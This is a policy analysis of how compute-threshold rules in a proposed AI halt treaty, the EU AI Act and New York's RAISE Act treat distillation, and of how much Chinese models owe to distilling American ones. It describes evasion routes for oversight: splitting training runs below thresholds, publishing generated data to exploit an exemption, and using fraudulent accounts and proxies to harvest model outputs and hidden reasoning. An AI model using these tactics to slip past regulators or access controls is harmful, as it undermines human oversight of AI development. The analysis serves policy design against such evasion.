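Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". Generating the teacher's answers changes no parameters, so it looks like ordinary inference, which the treaty permits. Neither the articles nor the notes mention distillation, and no provision adds the teacher's compute to the student's total. On-policy distillation is less clear, because the student generates answers, the teacher scores them and the program updates the student's weights in one continuous loop. An inspector could argue that the whole loop is a single process that optimises parameters.

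The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs either. A developer could put a model through ten successive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each without reporting any of them. Some of the wording weighs against this reading. The definition counts a large search over training settings, which consists of many trial runs, as a training run in its own right, and the treaty restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. According to the notes, the post-training limit is meant to prevent large modifications of old models, which splitting runs would allow. But the article on training does not expressly forbid splitting runs to avoid the rules, as the article on chips does for breaking up clusters.

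Above 10^22 FLOP, the authorities have much stronger powers. The developer must hand over all the training code and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an official whitelist. The definitions list "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, so the technical body could ban distillation in this range by leaving teacher-written data off the whitelist. Inspectors would then have to recognise such data, which is easy in a file of 800,000 worked solutions in the same style but hard when the teacher's text is mixed into a large web scrape.

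None of this applies below 10^22 FLOP, where the published runs on finished models probably fall. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and leave many details to annexes, so negotiators could still write a counting rule, and existing law offers a few examples to work from.

### Counting the teacher's work

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Exceeding this threshold triggers duties such as risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, but not a ban. The European Commission (2025) explains how to calculate a model's training compute.

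When a developer trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the training-compute total must include the compute used to generate that data, even for discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because all were needed to find those ten. If a model starts from existing weights, its total also includes the compute that went into those weights.

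Developers need not count toward the total the compute used to train the teacher or auxiliary models, such as the graders used in reinforcement learning. They also need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell such data apart from other public text.

The table applies the rule on private data to MIRI's limits to show how much the rule would matter. It assumes the same 30-billion-parameter student, which sees each token once, and a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, which uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates.

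| What counts towards the limit | Tokens within 10^22 FLOP | Tokens within 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 56 billion | 556 billion |
| Training and generation, every answer kept | 26 billion | 263 billion |
| Training and generation, one answer in ten kept | 4.6 billion | 46 billion |

With strict selection, the allowance falls by a factor of twelve. A dataset the size of DeepSeek's would still be well below the ban's threshold, but the run would use between 1 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP over three passes, enough to need approval. Counting the teacher's compute would therefore bring serious distillation to the inspectors' attention without prohibiting it, and the whitelist could then be used to restrict it further.

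The exemption for public data would be a serious weakness in a halt. One developer could generate a large set of answers and publish it, and every other developer could then train on it while counting only the compute for their own training. A follower that buys answers through an API usually doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, so it can only guess how much compute the answers took. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but a guess could easily be off by more.

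The guidelines are also more lenient toward developers who modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a developer takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the base model that took 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A distillation run at MIRI's post-training limit would use 1.5% of the original compute, far below the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

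As first passed in June 2025, before later amendments, New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of those, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This second test depends on where a model came from, so it avoids the need to count the teacher's compute. But $5 million is a high floor for distillation. Using up MIRI's entire post-training allowance would take 16 H100s running for 73 days, or 28,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that costs $84,000, less than a fiftieth of New York's minimum.

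### Reused models as a gap in thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) is the most direct analysis of this problem. It examines the AI Act and a US executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Both use compute thresholds as a proxy for capability. Distillation makes that proxy less reliable because the compute already used to train the teacher replaces some of what the student would have needed.

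They describe two ways a developer could exploit this. It could use a model below the threshold to train a better one that also stays below, reaching a level of capability that would otherwise have required a training run above the threshold. Or it could train a large teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the smaller student. A halt would outlaw training a new large teacher, but a follower could use an existing model instead. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which can be downloaded.

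Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing existing models cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. The evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from reinforcement learning, where agents that learned from existing agents matched those trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Much of the evidence on language models concerns size. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. But a smaller student shows a saving only if it performs as well as a model that would have taken more compute, and these students generally fell short of their teachers. In the one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates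 were not designed to measure savings. For a narrow skill such as competition maths, however, DeepSeek's results suggest that the saving may be more than tenfold.

One proposed remedy is to regulate a student model if its teacher was above the threshold, however little compute the student used. In a halt, this would amount to a ban on distilling frontier models. It would close the gap in principle, but to enforce it, inspectors would need to know where a student's training data came from. Under MIRI's draft, they don't see the data for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

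The other remedy is to divide the threshold by the expected compute saving whenever a developer reuses a model. A tenfold reduction would lower MIRI's post-training limit to 10^22 FLOP and its monitoring level to 10^21. The 30-billion-parameter student could be trained on at most 56 billion tokens, and training beyond 5.6 billion would need approval. DeepSeek's run would still be legal, but most versions of it would need approval.

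Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest counting any fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law for pre-training, in which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest change that is statistically detectable. Unlike MIRI's draft, their rule adds up fine-tuning done in several instalments, but it is far too lenient as a test for distillation. Even three passes over 8 billion tokens, a generous estimate for DeepSeek's students, come to less than 1% of 3.3 trillion, the lowest total of training tokens in the Commission's examples. Yet those students improved greatly. The scaling law describes general text prediction, so it doesn't capture how much a few well-chosen worked solutions can improve a model.

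A follower can also make up for limited training by using more compute each time it runs the student model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request usually substitutes for about 100 times more training compute, and that the substitution can go further in maths and programming. Training caps don't count this extra compute. The extra compute makes every answer more expensive, which limits its use in a mass-market product but matters less to a government with a few important problems to solve.

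### How better algorithms wear down a fixed cap

Even a well-drafted cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites yearly reductions in the compute needed that range from 3 times to 60 times. Scher and colleagues use the lowest figure and note that progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.

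If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, after t years a developer under a fixed cap can build a model that would have taken r^t times as much compute at the start.

| Yearly reduction | Time until 10^23 FLOP does the work of 10^24 | Cap after two years that matches 10^24 today | Cluster after two years that matches 16 H100s today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.8 chips |
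| 10 times | 1 year | 10^22 FLOP | 0.16 chips |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.004 chips |

At the slow end, regulators would have to cut the cap tenfold about every two years. At the fast end, the regime would fail within months because the unmonitored hardware would include ordinary consumer machines.

Both ends of the range apply to unrestricted research. If the draft's research restrictions worked, progress would be slower than any of these estimates, although followers could still adopt methods published before the halt. Multiplying these rates by the tenfold saving from reuse would also be wrong, because the two figures probably overlap. Some of the measured progress comes from better training data, and stronger models wrote some of that data.

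The draft provides for lowering the limits. The technical body can test models that developers train within the rules, and if small runs produce surprisingly strong models, its director can immediately change the thresholds for thirty days. The change lasts longer only if the United States and China both agree.

Lowering the cap works better against new pre-training than against distillation, which uses far less compute. To prohibit one pass of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distillation run, negotiators would have to cut the post-training limit by a factor of nearly 70, to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, the upper estimate of the compute for that pass. A single H100 can do that much arithmetic in about two and a half weeks, so they would have to enforce the limit on individual chips.

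## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation today

Followers distil frontier models on a large scale, but nobody has published a measurement of how much ability they gain from it. Almost all the evidence concerns Chinese developers, the closest followers of the American leaders. There are fairly good records of what these developers collected, but its effect on their models can only be inferred, and people who know the industry well disagree about it.

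### What American companies have disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using false accounts to collect training data from its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, combines the two disclosures.

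| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

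The Alibaba traffic ran from 22 April to 5 June, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The three developers in the February disclosure reached it through proxy services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic traced the traffic to the developers using IP addresses, request metadata and similar technical evidence. It linked some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

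Some of the requests make little sense except as training data. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce worked solutions like those that made the models distilled from R1 so strong. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This shows that MiniMax wanted to distill from the newest model, but because switching models takes little effort, it doesn't show how much MiniMax gained by doing so.

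Anthropic's rivals reported similar activity. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Google found a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting its model's reasoning.

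SCSP cautions that the exchange counts are Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. They are also lower bounds, because they leave out whatever Anthropic did not detect and everything the same developers collected from other companies' models.

### What 13 million exchanges amount to

An exchange can be one line or a long stretch of programming. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, responded to the February disclosure with *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the newsletter Interconnects. He assumed an average of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would put MiniMax's 13 million exchanges at 130 to 325 billion tokens.

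That is a lot of text for post-training. Lambert and colleagues used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune their own model, Olmo 3. Of three well-known open datasets listed in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, the largest has about 10 billion tokens and the one from 2023 has only 10 million. A follower with a 30-billion-parameter student could still train on all the text MiniMax collected within MIRI's post-training limit, although the run would need approval.

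The amount of useful text is probably smaller. Each request from an agent usually includes the history of the task so far, so successive exchanges repeat much of the same material. Developers also discard poor answers before training.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses Lambert's total for the three developers to argue that the campaigns mattered. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares that total with the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI, a research group, estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of the total would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude". But a third of Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens is only 8 to 21 times R1's dataset. The developers also did not share the total equally. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than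 R1's dataset.

Lambert considers DeepSeek's share of the data negligible for its next flagship model and guesses that a small team collected it. He thinks the other two sets of data are large enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, if the developer can work out how to use them. That may be difficult, because researchers have often seen data from a particular teacher model make a student model worse.

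### What Chinese documents show

Evidence from the followers' side avoids some of the problems with accusations by their competitors. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models has moved beyond academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese companies now sell or build software that automates distillation, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

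The individual projects are small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

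A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can keep the good answers from expensive queries and train on them repeatedly. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

The review shows that distillation is common. It is weaker evidence about China's strongest models, because most of the published examples involve smaller student models and teacher models well behind the frontier. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

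### The case that followers depend on it

CNAS makes the fullest public argument that the followers depend heavily on distillation, which it infers mostly from their behaviour. MiniMax and Moonshot are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and they put a lot of work into getting Claude's answers. CNAS writes that this would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them.

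But distillation can be worthwhile without being essential. Answers bought through a proxy cost little compared with a large training run, so a company would collect them even for a small improvement. Mowshowitz makes this point about Moonshot in *On Kimi K3*, a review of the company's latest model.

CNAS also cites people inside the Chinese industry. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation from American models is widespread. Only two people made these remarks, and one is an academic, but the remarks run against their national interest, which makes them more credible than if an American competitor had made them.

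The remaining argument is about data. American developers pay companies such as Scale AI and Mercor for worked solutions by human experts and for practice environments in which models can learn by trial and error. China's equivalent industry is underdeveloped, so CNAS suspects that Chinese developers get from Claude what their American rivals buy from experts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. It describes American developers as distilling from humans, and Chinese developers as distilling from American models because that is much cheaper. It argues that China has plenty of experts and could build a data industry quickly if it had to.

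So the absence of such an industry is evidence that Chinese developers use distillation, but it doesn't show that they would be stuck without it. Kevin Xu, an investor, expects the same response in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. He thinks losing access would be a temporary setback for some developers, and worst for the independent ones, since large technology companies have rich data of their own. However, Anthropic's largest count is for Alibaba, one of the biggest technology companies in China, so developers with other data evidently still want Claude's.

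### Why sceptics think the effect is small

The technical argument that followers don't depend heavily on distillation rests on how developers now train their best models. They mostly use distilled answers early in post-training, to give the model a first grasp of a skill. Large gains then come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model learns from its own attempts. The Zyphra researcher argues that a follower cut off from American models would lose only the head start. DeepSeek's R1 work had already shown that a base model could learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with somewhat odd output. A developer can also have its model answer each question many times, then train it on the correct answers, which takes more compute than distillation but doesn't require a teacher model.

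A teacher model's worked solutions don't solve what this account describes as the harder problems in reinforcement learning: building varied practice environments, writing checks that the model can't cheat, and keeping the system running efficiently.

The argument is incomplete, since Anthropic says the developers also used Claude to grade answers and write tasks. CNAS points out that grading matters more as tasks become harder to check. A simple program can verify a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly translated an entire codebase into another programming language takes a capable grader. Lambert doubts that developers use Claude for grading at scale. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, he says that model graders are messy, that the strongest models are too expensive to use this way, and that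 Anthropic reported very few grading exchanges.

Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where the American leaders are far ahead and the follower has no data of its own. A few good answers can then help the follower's model begin to learn the skill, but reaching a model like K3 still takes many more steps. Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, as small-scale experiments had already shown. Teams building open reasoning models have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers.

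Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning and that its share is shrinking. In February he wrote that he would not call it "a crucial factor" in the Chinese developers' post-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily translate its effect into months of catching up. He has a stake in the debate, since his team distils other companies' models and restrictions could affect its work. He also knows from that work how much effort it takes to improve a model using another model's answers.

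Sources disagree about whether distillers obtain the hidden reasoning of closed models. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal researcher, finds no evidence that they obtain it in full. Lambert thinks they do get reasoning out by working around the API's intended behaviour, and that without it the data would be very hard to train on. Anthropic's account, somewhere between the two, describes attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and prompts that made Claude reconstruct it afterwards. A reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

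*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) mainly argues that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. It might substantially advance models close to the frontier, or mostly benefit small ones. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. If exchanges with Claude were the main source of ability, DeepSeek's models should be weaker than theirs. The comparison is limited because Claude was not the only possible teacher. OpenAI says DeepSeek was also harvesting its models, and nobody has published the number of those exchanges.

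Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow so closely. Distillation supplies only training data, and followers get algorithms and hardware in other ways, including legitimate research, hiring and theft. In 2023, for instance, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how the company develops its technology.

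Followers also borrow from leaders in ways that don't involve a teacher model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers replicating innovations as a separate way for developers with little compute to keep up. Companies with a lot of compute developed reasoning models and scaling laws, and others then reproduced them. The capability a follower derives from leaders is therefore larger than the part it owes to distillation.

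### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026 and published its weights later that month. On general benchmarks, it came close to the best American models of the time. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

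Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Fable in developing K3 and had built an internal platform for distilling American models at scale. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Other researchers objected that the White House had shown no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

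If Xia's dates are right, Fable can have played only a small part, perhaps in the last stage of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks it probably had no effect. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3, and that much of it probably came from Fable. But the argument about dates applies only to Fable. By February, Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models to Moonshot, which could have used them to train K3 at any point.

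Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask and that its prose closely resembles Fable's. Lambert attributes the misidentification to training on Claude's text, which often contains the name. Both behaviours suggest that text from Claude somehow reached K3's training data. They are poor evidence of how much it helped, because a student model can pick up a teacher's style without its ability, as the 2023 imitation experiments showed.

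In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' testing bodies report two tests of K3's skill at cyberattacks. In the first, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. K3 never took full control of the target, while the most capable American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished six and seven times in ten. K3 did outperform GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which reached step 11.

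The assessors did not examine distillation. Others have cited their results in arguments about it because K3 is weak at cyberattacks but strong elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this difference. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz says that American models refuse many cyber requests, so a model trained on their answers would have few examples to learn from. The assessors switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, so they measured stronger models than any outside customer could query.

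The explanation is plausible, but the results could have other causes. Moonshot may have given cyber skills little attention, or K3 may be weaker at difficult reasoning in general and look better on easier benchmarks. One tester in the same discussion leaned towards the latter.

Mowshowitz puts K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, with six as the best guess. He also reports an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that its pre-training is about eight months behind. K3's post-training is closer to the frontier, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to distillation. On these figures, strong post-training closed perhaps two months of the eight-month gap, and distillation was one contributor among several. Distillation's full effect could exceed two months, because K3's post-training might have lagged further than its pre-training without a teacher, and distilled text may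 also have entered the pre-training.

K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. There was therefore no unusual jump that a new source of distilled data might explain, although distillation may have contributed to the trend itself. Moonshot attributes much of the improvement to its own engineering, and reports that changes in design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into ability. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, lists nine specialist models that Moonshot trained by reinforcement learning and then combined through on-policy distillation. Much of K3's post-training was therefore distillation, but from Moonshot's own models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, said he didn't think distillation could explain away K3's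 performance.

### Borrowing in the other direction

American developers distil other companies' models too. When Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he was asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. He said "Partly" and that AI companies generally distil one another, Lambert reports in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. But McGuire says the leading American companies do not distil from each other.

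American developers also borrow from Chinese models. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital reports in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have been building products on Chinese open models.

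If nearly everyone distils, distillation alone can't explain why some followers are much closer to the frontier than others. Compute, engineering and the quality of the base model must account for much of the difference. The American examples also make it harder to trace where an ability came from. If Moonshot learned from Claude and Thinking Machines learned from Kimi, some of Inkling's skill may have come from Claude even if no one at Thinking Machines queried it.

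### Why nobody can read the share off a finished model

Followers can also learn from frontier models without running a distillation campaign. People post chatbot conversations, model-written code and worked reasoning online, and developers collect this text with the rest of the web for pre-training. The Zyphra researcher doubts that even Microsoft, which tried to build a reasoning model without any such examples, removed them all. A model that was never deliberately distilled from another may therefore still sound like Claude and share some of its habits.

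Indirect use is harder still to count. A developer might use GPT to produce examples to train a small model that cleans up documents, use that model to prepare a vast dataset, and then train a large model on that dataset. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT, and there is no agreed answer. Estimates of distillation's share will depend on whether they include this kind of data processing, which Lambert says makes up most distillation.

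The companies with the best records also have an interest in how others read them. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, and in the same disclosure it argues that their progress is no evidence against the chip export controls it supports. The controls look more effective if followers owe their success to Claude than if they succeeded through their own ingenuity. Moonshot has the opposite interest. These interests matter less for the exchange counts, which Anthropic can observe directly, than for the claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, which it can't observe directly.

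Benchmarks are also biased towards competition maths, programming and other skills with checkable answers. These skills transfer well from teacher to student, but developers would work on them anyway because customers pay for them. CNAS acknowledges this difficulty. Chinese models do better on programming benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, which could be because they distilled the easier skills or because developers with limited resources concentrated on commercially useful ones. Charts of the gap over time don't identify the cause either. SCSP shows the gap narrowing from about 26 points on Epoch AI's index in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to 9 by November 2025, and warns that "convergence does not establish causation."

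### How one could measure it

The direct test of distillation's contribution is to train the same model with and without the teacher's data and compare the results. CNAS describes this experiment and explains that outsiders can't run it on a Chinese flagship model because they don't have the base model, the developer's private training data or the distilled answers. A test at that scale would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

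A smaller version of this comparison is feasible because post-training an open model is cheap. Giving one student model Claude's answers and the other nothing would exaggerate the effect, because any serious developer without Claude's answers would train on something else. The second student should therefore train on the best substitute available for the same money, such as its own filtered answers or solutions by human experts. A third could learn from an open-weight model. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI, the American testing body, study whether open models already provide the same benefit, in which case cutting off Claude would change little.

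All the students should then go through the same reinforcement learning before anyone tests them. If the sceptics are right, the distilled student would start with a large advantage and lose most of it by the end of this training. If the advantage persisted, the researchers could keep training the other students until they caught up, and record the extra compute and time this took. That would measure how much a teacher speeds up a follower. The tests should include tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the training questions, and the base model should predate most of the model-written text on the web.

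Such an experiment would give a figure for one base model and a few skills. That figure might not hold for a student model a hundred times larger, or for tasks that take an agent days, and it would be out of date within a year or so because methods change quickly.

### The range

On the lowest estimate consistent with the evidence, distillation saves followers money on expert data and helps them start on new skills sooner, and losing access would set a strong developer back only temporarily. On the highest, it is the main reason Chinese models have stayed as close to the frontier as they have, as American officials believe. Distillation must contribute something, given tens of millions of exchanges and the effort that went into hiding them, but it cannot account for everything, because followers still have to pre-train their own large models and run their own reinforcement learning. Toner's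 judgement that the boost is real but probably not the largest factor fits the public record best. Followers probably depend on distillation most in agentic coding and tool use, which the largest campaigns targeted, and less in maths, where they have many other teachers and can check their own answers. No published evidence supports putting a percentage on distillation's contribution.

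## How the gap changes when the leader stops improving

How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation has not been measured, but it would matter more in a halt than it does now, because once followers have no stronger model to learn from, they can improve only through their own research. Today's gap between leader and follower is therefore a poor forecast of the gap after the leader stops improving.

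On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer split Chinese capability into homegrown and American-derived parts. They did so for one situation, in which no deal with China is possible and American companies limit their pace anyway. The American-derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, purchased reinforcement learning environments, researchers returning to China, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their own work. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large influence and looks relatively easy to fix.

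To predict the effect of a halt, it helps to sort the follower's sources of progress by whether they depend on the leader's continued improvement, rather than by whether they are American or homegrown. Distillation and copying algorithms yield less as the follower catches up, and eventually nothing. Smuggled chips and purchased training environments are American in origin, but they keep working after the leader stops, so in a halt they have the same effect as homegrown capability.

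### What "six months behind" measures

The gap in months is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded that score on 23 April, which puts the Chinese model six months behind.

Other estimates of the gap differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the same model only 93 days behind the best closed ones. The analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American companies' lead at six to nine months. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. The Chinese commentator 祁 (2026) writes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, then fell out of the top ten when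 the firm moved to harder tasks in October. K3.1 Pro now has 47 points on the index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Six months is a reasonable middle value, but all these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How long the follower needs to catch up depends on its own rate of progress, and some of that progress may come from the leader.

While the leader is still improving, a steady gap means that the follower is advancing just as fast, whatever the source of its progress. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed the frontier by a fairly constant lag. The followers' own research might be as fast as the leader's, or it might be slower, with borrowing from the leader making up the difference. A halt that binds only the leader would separate the two explanations, because the borrowing would fade while the followers' research continued.

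### A simple model of the gap

The following equation is an illustration and not a forecast. It has the same form as the diffusion model in Gan's economic study of a pause:

gap′ = g − h − k × gap

Here gap′ is the rate at which the gap changes, g is the leader's speed, h is the follower's speed from its own research, and k is the strength of distillation. The gap is measured in months of frontier progress, where one month is how far the leader advanced in a month before the halt. A racing leader therefore has g = 12 months of progress per year. We assume the follower's own research is half as fast, so h = 6, and that k = 1 per year.

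During the race, the gap settles where the right-hand side is zero:

gap = (g − h) / k = (12 − 6) / 1 = 6 months

When the gap is steady, distillation gives the follower 6 months of progress a year. Together with the 6 months it makes on its own, this matches the leader's 12. Distillation is stronger when the gap is larger, so a gap above this size shrinks and one below it grows.

In a mutual halt, g and h are both zero and only distillation remains. The gap after t years is

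gap = 6 × e^(−t)

It halves about every 0.7 years, or 8.3 months. Without distillation it would stay at 6 for as long as the halt lasted.

In a one-sided halt, g is zero but h is still 6, and the solution is

gap = 12 × e^(−t) − 6

The gap reaches zero when e^(−t) is one half, again after about 0.7 years. The two times match only because the follower's homegrown and distilled progress were equal at the start. If the leader cut off all distillation on the day it halted, the follower would need a year to catch up. In either case, the follower then passes the leader and continues at its homegrown speed, since it has nothing more to learn from a model it has overtaken.

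| Time since the halt began | Mutual halt | Mutual halt, no distillation | One-sided halt | One-sided halt, no distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months behind | 6 behind | 6 behind | 6 behind |
| 6 months | 3.6 behind | 6 behind | 1.3 behind | 3 behind |
| 1 year | 2.2 behind | 6 behind | 1.8 ahead | Level |
| 2 years | 0.8 behind | 6 behind | 7.8 ahead | 6 ahead |

In the mutual halt, all of the follower's catching up comes from distillation. In the one-sided halt, distillation lets the follower overtake the leader less than four months sooner, and after that its progress depends entirely on its own research.

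The same equation covers pacing. If the leader slows from 12 to 9, its lead shrinks from 6 months and settles at 3. If it slows to 6, its lead shrinks towards zero, but the follower never passes it. If it slows to 3, the follower passes it after about 13 months. The slowest speed at which a leader can stay ahead indefinitely is therefore the follower's homegrown speed, which is the number most needed to answer tilmanr and Schaeffer's question.

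### The same gap with different followers

A racing gap of 6 months isn't enough to determine h and k separately, because any pair that satisfies h + 6k = 12 produces it. The follower could be doing everything itself, borrowing everything, or something in between.

| Homegrown speed, h | Distillation strength, k | One-sided halt: time to draw level | One-sided halt: follower's lead after 2 years | Mutual halt: time for the gap to halve |
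|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 months | 18 months | Never |
| 9 | 0.5 | 7 months | 13 months | 17 months |
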